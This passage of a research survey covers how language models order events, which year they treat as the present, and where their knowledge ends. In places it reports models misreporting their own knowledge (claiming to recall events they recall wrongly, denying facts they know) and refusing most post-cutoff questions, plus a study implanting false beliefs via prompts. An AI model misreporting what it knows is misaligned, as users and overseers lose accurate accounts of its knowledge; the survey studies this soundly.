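| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 56.9% | 61.2% |

The prompt also listed the events, so a model could copy their order from either the list or the story. When at least one of the two matched the order in which the events happened, DeepSeek got 91% to 92% of before/after pairs right. When neither did, as in most flashbacks, its accuracy fell to 74%, and GPT-6 Luna's fell to 71%.

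A model that tracked only the order of mention would get all of those flashbacks wrong, so the two models must also use what the story says about when things happened. They still lean towards the order of mention, which accounts for about three quarters of their errors on pairs told in reverse. Gemini relied much more on the list, and its accuracy was between 23% and 38% whenever the list put the later event first. *Burn After Reading* (2025) reports a milder bias of this kind in models that process images. Those models judged statements about a series of pictures more easily when the wording followed the order of the pictures.

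Sakhawat and colleagues suggest that the models misread single relations rather than failing to combine them. A model that correctly places A before B and B before C should be able to infer that A came before C. Only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors on events at least two sentences apart occurred when it had got two such steps right. But this figure counts missing answers as errors, and a missing row removes many of the intermediate steps, so it probably overstates the role of misreading. The reference answers are also imperfect, since each story has only one annotation and 32 of the 360 sets of answers are logically impossible.

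### Ordering known events from memory

A model can also order events it learned about in training. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) asked six models which of two events from Wikipedia happened first. The models had difficulty with this, although they could date events reasonably well. Part of the reason may be that some pairs of events happened in the same year, so knowing the year was not enough. The models were also much worse at giving an event's exact day than its year.

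Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested whether GPT-4.1 could order events whose years it already knew. They asked it for the year of each event, kept 100 events that it dated correctly, one from each year of the 20th century, and had it sort random selections of them. The last column of the table shows the share of pairs in the right order, calculated from their average Kendall correlations.

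| Events in the list | Lists in perfect order | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 94.0% |
| 20 | 0% | 93.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 83.0% |

Most of the collapse in the middle column, which Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman emphasise, follows from a steady rate of small errors. Five events make 10 pairs and ten events make 45. If the model had a 94% chance of ordering each pair correctly, independently of the others, it would sort 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, of the five-event lists perfectly and 0.94⁴⁵, or 6%, of the ten-event lists. These figures are close to the observed 45% and 10%. The model's accuracy on each pair clearly falls only in the longest lists.

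It is more surprising that GPT-4.1 made these errors at all, since it had given the exact year of every event when asked. It apparently doesn't use all those years when it writes a sorted list straight away. It did somewhat better when most events were at least 50 years apart. This would make sense if it sorted by approximate dates, like those that probes read from names, but nobody looked inside the model to check.

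The results for US presidents suggest that GPT-4.1 can also recite a memorised sequence. It sorted only 36% of lists of ten presidents perfectly. The test left out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump because their terms were not consecutive. Given all 43 remaining presidents, GPT-4.1 almost always put them in the right order, but 95% of its answers also included presidents who weren't on the list.

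Written reasoning removed the errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking sorted every list of presidents perfectly, as did GPT-5 at medium and high reasoning effort. At minimal effort, GPT-5 did about as badly as GPT-4.1 on long lists. In one example, Claude wrote out the presidents' terms of office before sorting the list. A reasoning model's perfect score may therefore show that it can recall dates and sort them in writing, not that its activations contain an exact order.

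Reasoning helps less when a model lacks the dates. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) gives the example of a baggage allowance for airline crews that was first $100, then $300 and then $150. Without the relevant documents, all nine models tested put the amounts in order of size, but eight got the chronological order right when given the documents.

### Contradictory answers

Some models answer "yes" both when asked whether event A happened before event B and when asked whether A happened after B. *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) tests for this with 448 yes/no questions about news articles, arranged in 224 pairs. The two questions in each pair differ only in "before" and "after", so giving the same answer to both is a contradiction.

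Kim and Hwang count a pair as inconsistent if at least one answer is wrong. This includes pairs in which both answers are wrong, although a model that simply has the order backwards doesn't contradict itself. Assuming that exactly one question in each pair should get a "yes", the share of real contradictions is

2 × (share of pairs with an error) − 2 × (share of wrong answers)

| Model | Correct answers | Pairs with an error | Contradictory pairs |
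|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 57.6% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 39.7% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.8% | 36.6% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 20.1% | 13% |

A model answering at random would contradict itself on half of the pairs, so Llama 3 8B is barely better than chance. The models also made many mistakes on TRACIE, a dataset about events that a story implies but doesn't state. For example, if a boy loses his cap on a roller coaster and finds it after the ride, he presumably started looking for it after he got off. GPT-4o judged 80.1% of such statements correctly and Llama 3 8B only 57.4%.

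Kim and Hwang reduced the contradictions by having a model write the opposite question, answer it, and then use that question and answer to help answer the original. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on the news questions from 86.4% to 93.8% and cut contradictions from 13% to about 4%. The method helped little on questions with explicit dates.

Some newer models still contradict themselves. Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify each pair of events in both directions, first to second and second to first. The two answers were incompatible for 37.6% of pairs with Qwen3.7 Flash, 21.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 6.4% with GPT-6 Luna and 0.3% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But DeepSeek was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs it answered. When the researchers replaced each model's answers with the closest logically consistent set, accuracy on the answered pairs rose by at most 2.5 points.

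## The year a model takes to be the present

A model's weights stay fixed as time passes, so the year it treats as the present may be out of date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that a model had "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept suspecting a trick. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite this episode as a reason to ask which year models treat as the present. They measure that year in two ways. They infer the "associative current year" from the model's choice of verb tense, and they get the "declarative current year" by asking the model what year it is.

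### Where "was" gives way to "is"

The researchers find the associative current year by giving a model the prompt "In [year] there" with a series of years. After "In 1960 there", the next word should be "was" or "were", and after "In 2060 there" it should be "will". They add up the probabilities of "was" and "were" for the past, and of "is", "are" and "will" for the present and future. They group the present with the future because English doesn't separate them clearly ("In 2025 there is" could continue with "an election scheduled"). In every base model they tested, these five words together had over 90% of the probability on average.

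The associative current year is the first year for which the present and future total is higher than the past total. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Year | was | were | is | are | will | Past | Present and future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 2022 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 2023 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
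| 2024 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

Here the associative current year is 2023. Only the first switch away from "was" counts, so the year would still be 2023 if the model used "was" again for 2040.

Other wordings, such as "In [year], with his credit card, he", produced a similar switch. The researchers also put the verb before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2010" and "The mood is celebratory in 2010", and compared the probabilities of the whole sentences. In both tenses, the probability rose towards the end of the training data and then fell sharply. This is only limited support, because a model that had only learned how often text mentions each year would show the same pattern.

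Two tests based on facts didn't clearly show which year models take to be the present. In one, the prompts named an event instead of a year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Four OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense throughout, even for events as late as 2028. However, some of the future events were ambiguous. Los Angeles, the example for 2028, also hosted the Summer Olympics in 1932 and 1984, and the prompt for the 2024 US election is identical to the one for 2016. The other test asked for the latest holder of 18 titles, such as the most recent winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. Base models named the holder as of 2023 in only 4% of their answers and an earlier one in 81%. Models trained to follow instructions declined to answer more than half the time.

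### Thirteen models and the end of their training data

The associative current year is usually near the end of a base model's training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues also ran a version that included the month ("In [year] [month] there").

| Base model | Training data ends | Associative current year | Version with months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 |
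| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 | November 2020 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |
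| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |

The average error is 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for a perplexity-based method, which looks for the dated versions of Wikipedia articles that a model predicts best. But the 13 models have only two cutoff years, 2020 and 2023, and always guessing 2023 would give an average error of 1.15 years. Better evidence is that all five models with data up to 2020 switch tense in 2019 or 2020, while all eight with data up to 2023 switch between 2021 and 2024.

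With months, the average error falls slightly, to 0.75 years. More than half of this comes from OLMo 2 7B, which doesn't switch until January 2029. Without that model, the average would be less than five months. It is unclear why OLMo 2 7B is so far off when the smaller OLMo 2 1B is only a month late.

A switch in tense near the end of the data is expected, given how people write. Someone writing in 2019 might write "In 2019 there are", while someone writing in 2023 would write "In 2019 there were". The older a year is, the larger the share of texts mentioning it that were written afterwards.

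The researchers checked this against OLMo 2's training data, which is public. Pre-training had two stages, the first on a large collection of web text and the second on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. They took samples from each stage and built two simple prediction rules from counts. One rule counts which of the five verbs follows the exact phrase "In [year] there". The other counts how often a year and one of the verbs appear in the same sentence. Each rule has an associative current year of its own:

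| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

All four moved later in stage 2. The models' switch stayed fairly stable within each stage, and later training to follow instructions barely moved it. This is good evidence that the models learn the switch from the text, although the second collection also differed from the first in other ways. The count of the exact phrase matches the models better than the looser count does, especially in stage 1.

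### A direction for tense at the year token

Van Adrichem and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to study how OLMo 2 7B gets from the year to the tense, using pairs of prompts with years between 1000 and 4000. They found a single direction in the model's activations at the year's last token. When they swapped the values along this direction between two prompts, the model gave the tense that fit the other prompt's year. The swap worked from layer 4 to layer 22.

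Swapping along a random direction gave the expected tense in 14% of pairs, exactly the share in which the tense didn't need to change. DAS scored 0% on an untrained copy of the network, but this control is less informative because an untrained network presumably never predicts any of the five verbs.

Ablating the attention heads or neurons, five layers at a time, affected the tense most at the year in the early layers and at the last token in the later layers. This path resembles the direct route Niwa and colleagues found, by which a year in the prompt helps the model select a footballer's club.

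In the early layers, the swap also worked when the replacement activation came from a number that isn't a year, such as 1789 in the sum "999 - 1 + 1789 is". The success rate fell from 91% in layer 8 to 62% in layer 18 and 35% in layer 20. The swap did not work well with ordinary words, as in "In summary there". The direction therefore seems to encode something about the number itself in early layers and to become more specific to dates in later ones. All nine sums ended in a number between 1066 and 2001, so they show that such numbers can shift a verb to the past tense, but not that 2750 would shift it to the future tense.

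The direction carries information about the number in the prompt. The model's present is the point at which later layers switch from "was" to "will", and that point may exist only in the weights, with no activation representing the current year. The direction also needn't contain an ordered timeline, because the test has only two outcomes and a direction that just separated numbers below about 2024 from higher ones would pass it too.

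### The year a model states

The declarative current year is the average of the years a model gives in response to ten prompts, rounded to a whole year. Base models get unfinished texts such as "Today, the year is", and models trained to follow instructions get questions or requests such as "As of today, what is the year?" The table shows the declarative current year, the standard deviation across the prompts and the average probability of the year the model chose.

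| OLMo 2 model | Stated year | Standard deviation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, after stage 1 | 2015 | 2.3 | 4.3% |
| 1B, after stage 2 | 2011 | 15.0 | 6.1% |
| 7B, after stage 2 | 2016 | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| 1B, after instruction training | 2023 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 7B, after instruction training | 2023 | 0 | 52.5% |
| 1B, instruction training without years | 2021 | 0 | 19.0% |

The base models' answers match neither the end of their data nor its most frequent year, which was 2008 in stage 1 and 2010 in stage 2. The mismatch doesn't necessarily show confusion, since a document containing "Today, the year is" could come from any year. An assistant, however, has to answer from its own position in time, and instruction training includes examples of this.

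To find out what in those examples sets the year, van Adrichem and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on altered versions of them. In one version, they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model still gave one consistent year, but it was 2021 instead of 2023. In eight other versions, they shifted every number in the range 1000 to 9999 by a fixed amount, such as 200 years. The stated year moved by exactly the same amount in seven of these models and was one year off in the eighth.

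Learning to answer questions therefore makes a model give a consistent year, and the years in the examples determine which one. The experiment doesn't show which mentions of years matter, because the shift changes ordinary historical dates as well as any statements about today's date or the model's cutoff. A few statements of the latter kind might be enough to determine the year the model gives.

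The researchers then used ablation again to look for the path that leads to the stated year in OLMo 2 7B. They used four groups of prompts, with endings such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The tokens and layers that mattered were similar within each group but differed between groups. The first token often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. Models tend to attend heavily to the first token of any text, so removing its information can disrupt the whole calculation.

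They conclude that the stated year has no consistent mechanism and doesn't use the same path as verb tense. The evidence for this is weaker than for the tense direction, because they did not try DAS on the stated year. They also appear to have used the base model, whose stated year varied from the start. The instruction-trained model would be a fairer test for a common mechanism, because it gives the same year for all ten prompts.

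### Attempts to change both years

Developers usually tell a deployed model the date in its system prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports that the chat templates of many open models insert it automatically. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether stating the date in the prompt also changes the tense a model uses, and compared this with two ways of changing the weights. All three started from OLMo 2 1B.

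The first method was to give the model the system prompt "The current year is [target year]" for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version whose instruction training had included a system prompt with the year 2023 stated the target year in 94.6% of cases (332 of 351). Its associative current year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases (six) and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Without that training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

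The second method was instruction training on shifted years. The third was weight editing, which makes a small calculated change to the weights of some neuron layers so that a chosen prompt leads to a new answer. The researchers used ROME, which replaces a single fact, to change the stated year, and MEMIT, which replaces many facts at once, to change the tense. Each cell of the table gives the stated year first and the associative current year second.

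| Target year | System prompt | Shifted training | Edit to stated year | Edit to tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
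| 2041 | 2041, 2024 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Shifted training seems to work for tense when the target year is 2029 or 2041. The researchers also count the result for 2017 as close, but the model gave 2020 for all four past targets, so that result was close only because 2017 happens to be near 2020.

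The two future targets have a different problem, which shows up in a second measure. For each year from 1900 to 2250, it takes

−log(probability of the right tense)

and averages the results. The right tense is the past before the target year and the present or future from then on. Giving both tenses equal probability in every year would score 0.69, and lower is better. The shifted models scored 0.81 for 2029, 1.24 for 2041 and 1.52 for 2058, all worse than a coin toss. The years before the first switch can't account for this, because there the past has the higher probability. The models must therefore have gone back to the past tense for many years after the switch. The same is true of the system prompt's match at 2029, which scored 0.91.

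The tense edits did much better, scoring 0.10 or less. However, the researchers trained each edit on 80% of the years between the old present and the new one, and on some later years. For the target 2223, they taught the model that each of about 160 years was now in the past. The edit also worked on the remaining years and on new sentences, but this doesn't show that the model has a single setting for the present. When asked for the year, the edited models still answered 2022 or 2023.

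Larger and newer models gave mixed results with the system prompt. This table shows the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly.

| Model | Stated year | Associative current year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
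| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Van Adrichem and colleagues rightly take this as confirmation that prompting can't reliably change the tense, but Qwen3.5 27B is a substantial exception. It switched tense in exactly the right year for 187 targets, and the score doesn't count switches that are one year off. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, the tense followed the prompt slightly or clearly more often than the stated year did. The strict separation between an easily changed stated year and a fixed tense therefore fits OLMo 2 1B better than models in general.

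A date in the prompt can also affect a model's accuracy in ways that reveal little about which year it takes to be the present. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, changed only the date in the system prompt, using every day of 2024. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions unrelated to time differed by up to 6 percentage points between the best and worst dates. No date was consistently better, and rewording the system prompt had a similar effect, so the differences seem to reflect general sensitivity to the prompt.

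Dates far from the present can lower accuracy more. Zahran and colleagues searched for dates that would disturb a model's output as much as possible. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on general knowledge questions by 36.5 percentage points. Of the models they tested, only the two Llama models had large drops, mostly because they refused to answer. This could mean that the models compare the date in the prompt with the date they take to be the present. But Llama's template also includes the model's knowledge cutoff, so the refusals may instead come from a conflict between two lines of the prompt.

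Training a model on facts from an earlier year can also move its present. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on answers that were correct in 2010, and its score on that year's answers rose to as much as 2.8 times the original. It adapted most easily to 2019, the year its answers had already matched best. Shifted training, however, did not move OLMo 2 1B's tense to 2008. The models and training data differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model's default answers may be easier to move into the past than its link between years and verb tense.

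Another option is to supply dates during pre-training. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022) trained models on texts together with their dates, which made the models easier to update when new text arrived. Changing the date attached to a text might also change the tense such a model uses after "In 2010 there". Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test a model of this kind.

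### Is a habit of tense a belief about now?

A switch from "was" to "will" is not enough to establish that a model believes a particular year is the present. The choice of tense could be a habit, like writing last year's date on a form in January despite knowing what year it is. The rule that counts verbs after "In [year] there" has an associative current year of 2024, although a table of counts has no beliefs. The same objection applies to the reference years that *The Other Mind* estimates from similarity ratings.

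*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposes criteria that could help to decide the matter, treating a fact as more deeply believed if the model uses it in related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally in the same way as other facts it has learned. The tense switch is hard to dislodge, but a habit could be too, so this doesn't establish a belief. The evidence on use in related tasks is against a shared belief, at least in OLMo 2 1B, because moving the tense switch to 2041 left the stated year at 2023. The failed tests with events and title-holders are also evidence against one, though less strongly, since a model can treat 2023 as the present without knowing who won that year's prizes.

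A better test would ask the edited model for something that depends on the present year without naming it, such as the age of a living person born in 1990. If the model answered 51, the edit to 2041 would have changed the year it uses for both tense and age. If it answered 33, the edit would have changed only which verbs follow which years. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers found one small change that shifted the tense for all years, the ages and the stated year together, without training on each year separately.

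Experiments on models' knowledge show a similar gap between direct and indirect questions. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. This worked for about 82.5% of questions about facts that had changed, but for only 19.2% of questions where a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff. Reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts based on recall also helped most on indirect questions.

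An instruction to assume a different date may change what a model writes more than the knowledge it uses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to forecast events as if they knew nothing after 2022. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between forecasts for events whose outcomes the models could have seen in training and those for events after their training. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, but their forecasts still benefited from knowledge of them. A model that accepts a new date in its reasoning could likewise still treat the old date as the present elsewhere.

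Training can make models treat information in a prompt more like their own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. When they then gave it new false facts, the share of simple questions on which it acted on the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. This method might let a single line in the prompt change both the year the model states and the tense it uses, but they did not try it on the current year. It also worked less well for events after the model's training data ends, because the model more often attributed them to the prompt. For a deployed model, today's date usually falls after that point.

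## Where a model's knowledge ends and whether the model can tell

A model's knowledge usually fades before its reported cutoff, the date at which the developer says the training data ends. When an earthquake strikes, newspapers cover it that week, and then inquiries, anniversaries and encyclopedia articles add more text about it for years. Training data that ends a month after the earthquake contains only the first reports. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, July 2025 for the end of its training data and February 2025 for the end of its reliable knowledge.

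Old copies of web pages make the end of a model's knowledge even less clear. A web crawl collects whatever is online at the time, including pages nobody has updated for years, so a crawl from 2023 still contains Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016.

### Which version of an article a model predicts best

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. To find it for Wikipedia, they took about 5,000 of the most edited articles and saved each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version:

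perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the perplexity. For each month, Cheng and colleagues dropped the most extreme 5% of articles and averaged the perplexity of the rest. They defined the effective cutoff as the month with the lowest average.

Repeated text makes this date earlier. Suppose a training set contains four copies of an article that name Boris Johnson as the British prime minister and one newer copy that names Rishi Sunak. A model that learned these proportions would give Johnson a probability of 0.8 and Sunak 0.2. Its loss at the name would therefore be lower on the old version (0.22) than on the new one (1.61), even though it was trained on both.

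| Models | Latest relevant training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | Wikipedia of March 2020 | March 2020 |
| Falcon-RW | Web pages up to February 2023 | Around January 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | Wikipedia of March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

To explain the gaps of three years or more, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for text that closely matched some version of each article. One cause was that new crawls contain old material. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023, even though the data also included a complete Wikipedia from March of that year. The other cause was duplicates, which developers try to delete with filters that miss copies differing by a few characters, and sometimes exact copies. Falcon-RW's developers left out every page from Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites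 remained.

Pythia provides a test of this explanation because a second version was trained on the same data with duplicates removed. The original data included three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. Without the duplicates, the sharp minimum at that month disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

The method finds the version that a model's predictions most resemble, which may be much older than the latest event the model has learned about. RedPajama 7B's effective cutoff is mid-2019, but van Adrichem and colleagues, using a tense-based method, estimate that its present is 2021. The two dates differ less for sources that add new documents without revising old ones. The perplexity of the Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo models on *New York Times* articles starts to rise with those from early 2020, when the models' web data ends.

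### Answers and refusals by date

Many companies don't give outsiders the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead asks models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 that would have been hard to guess in advance, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for faithfulness to a reference answer, and an algorithm looks for dates at which the average score changes abruptly.

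Grok 4 averaged 1.67 on events before November 2024. Its score then fell in two steps, and its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024 and 0.05 afterwards, while its refusals rose from 29% to 47% and then 95%. Smaller models tend to keep answering. Gemma 3 4B refused only 13% of questions after its drop.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model states | Measured drops |
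|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
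| GPT-OSS 120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with several drops may have gone through several phases of training, each with its own end date. That could be true of some models, but it probably doesn't explain the drop in February 2023. Eleven of the 35 models have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and they come from nine developers, which are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training in the same fortnight. The questions may become harder at that point, or the web data that developers share may become sparser. Grok 4 shows no drop there, so the later questions weren't impossible.

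A second problem is that refusals make the drop in score hard to interpret. The prompt includes instructions to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. GPT-4o refused 99% of the questions about events after the date when its score drops, so it may have lacked the knowledge or only learned to decline questions about later dates.

### Measuring the edge without refusals

FinCutBench avoids refusals by making the model choose one of four answers. It has 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, on economic data, policy, industries and prices in China and the United States. Li and colleagues fit each model's monthly accuracy with a high level, a straight decline and a low level. If the decline starts in month S and reaches the low level in month B, the accuracy in a month t between them is

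low + (high − low) × (B − t) / (B − S)

They call B the boundary. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a current model, S is October 2025 and B is June 2026, so the model has half the advantage on facts from February 2026 that it has on older facts.

| Model | Developer's knowledge cutoff | Decline starts | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | January 2025 | February 2025 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | None given | December 2025 | March 2026 |
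| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2025 | June 2026 |

Harder questions can't explain most of the decline. Four Qwen2.5 models, all released before the events in question, lost only 3 to 5 percentage points between the first and last four months of the test periods. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 47 points and GPT-6 Astra lost 50.

The exact months are less reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the boundary matches Anthropic's date, but when Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on random resamples of the questions, only 46% of the runs gave the same month. For Haiku 5.5, the boundary also matches, but it marks the end of the decline, so if June 2026 is the right date for reliable knowledge of these facts, reliability had already been falling for eight months by then.

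The measured boundary for GPT-5.6 Sol is June, four months after OpenAI's date, but June was the latest month the method allowed, because the questions for this model stop in July and the low level must last at least two months. On the American questions alone, the boundary was March. The result for GPT-6 Astra is firmer. OpenAI's date is 30 April 2026, the measured boundary is June, and every resample fell within a month of that boundary.

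Where a model's knowledge ends also depends on the kind of fact. Haiku 5.5's boundary was March 2026 for movements of whole markets, June for industries and August, again the latest month allowed, for economic data and policy. Different tests of one model can give cutoffs that are years apart. Llama 3.3 70B has a reported cutoff of December 2023, and LLMLagBench found that its performance last dropped in September 2023. Yet *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that its accuracy on American economic figures, share prices and interest rate decisions fell to chance after mid-2021. News stories repeat the name of an election winner far more often than a share's closing price, which may be why knowledge of economic and market figures ends earlier. *HindsightBench* (2026) therefore measures a model's cutoff on the task someone wants to use it for.

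### What models report about their own knowledge

When asked for its cutoff, a model often gives a date that is too early. GPT-OSS 120B gives September 2021, two years before its measured drop. That month was the reported cutoff of GPT-3.5, and the model may have learned it from the many web pages that quote early versions of ChatGPT.

Stating a cutoff date in the prompt can also change a model's answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. With a system prompt that gave its cutoff as October 2023, the model answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. Paleka and colleagues can't rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

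Qian and colleagues compared what models know with what they claim to know on 2,226 dated facts. In one version of each question, the model only chose a value. In another, each value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once with an admission of guessing. They measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Interest rates did not change in 78% of the months tested, so for rate decisions they averaged the separate accuracies for rises, cuts and unchanged rates. A model that always answered "unchanged" would therefore score a third on those decisions. Guessing would score about 27% overall.

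| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The first two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts. The last column is better evidence that GPT-5 knows more than it reports. But GPT-5 isn't necessarily wrong when it denies knowing a fact, since someone who could pick Intel's closing price from four options might still truthfully say they don't know it. The gap between GPT-5's accuracy and its claims was widest for share prices, where it was right 59% of the time and claimed to know 5%.

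GPT-5 does much better at reporting when its knowledge ends. Its accuracy and its claims to know facts both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, which matches its reported cutoff of September 2024, and it denied knowing any later fact. It also denied knowing 46% of the earlier facts, but still got 75% of those right. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had dropped. Claims of knowledge also depend on the prompt, since telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date almost eliminated them without affecting its accuracy.

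GPT-6 Astra declines to answer even more often. When Li and colleagues allowed "I don't know" on questions about January to September 2026, it declined 96.4% of them and got 98.4% of the rest right. Without that option, it scored 53.8% overall. If it gave the same answers to the questions it hadn't declined, it got about 52% of the others right, twice the rate of guessing.

Some models make the opposite error and claim to remember events that they recall wrongly. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) asked models about 100 prediction-market events from before the models' cutoffs. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognising events in every category, but almost all their recollections about politics and the weather were false. GPT-5 was right about every political and economic event it claimed to recall. Many of the questions needed a figure for a single day,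 such as the highest temperature in Miami on 29 August 2023, so a model could recognise the topic without knowing the answer.

### When the true date looks false

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 rejected Andrej Karpathy's statement that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pre-training data went only through 2024 and it had no internet access at first. It accepted the date and apologised once it could search the web.

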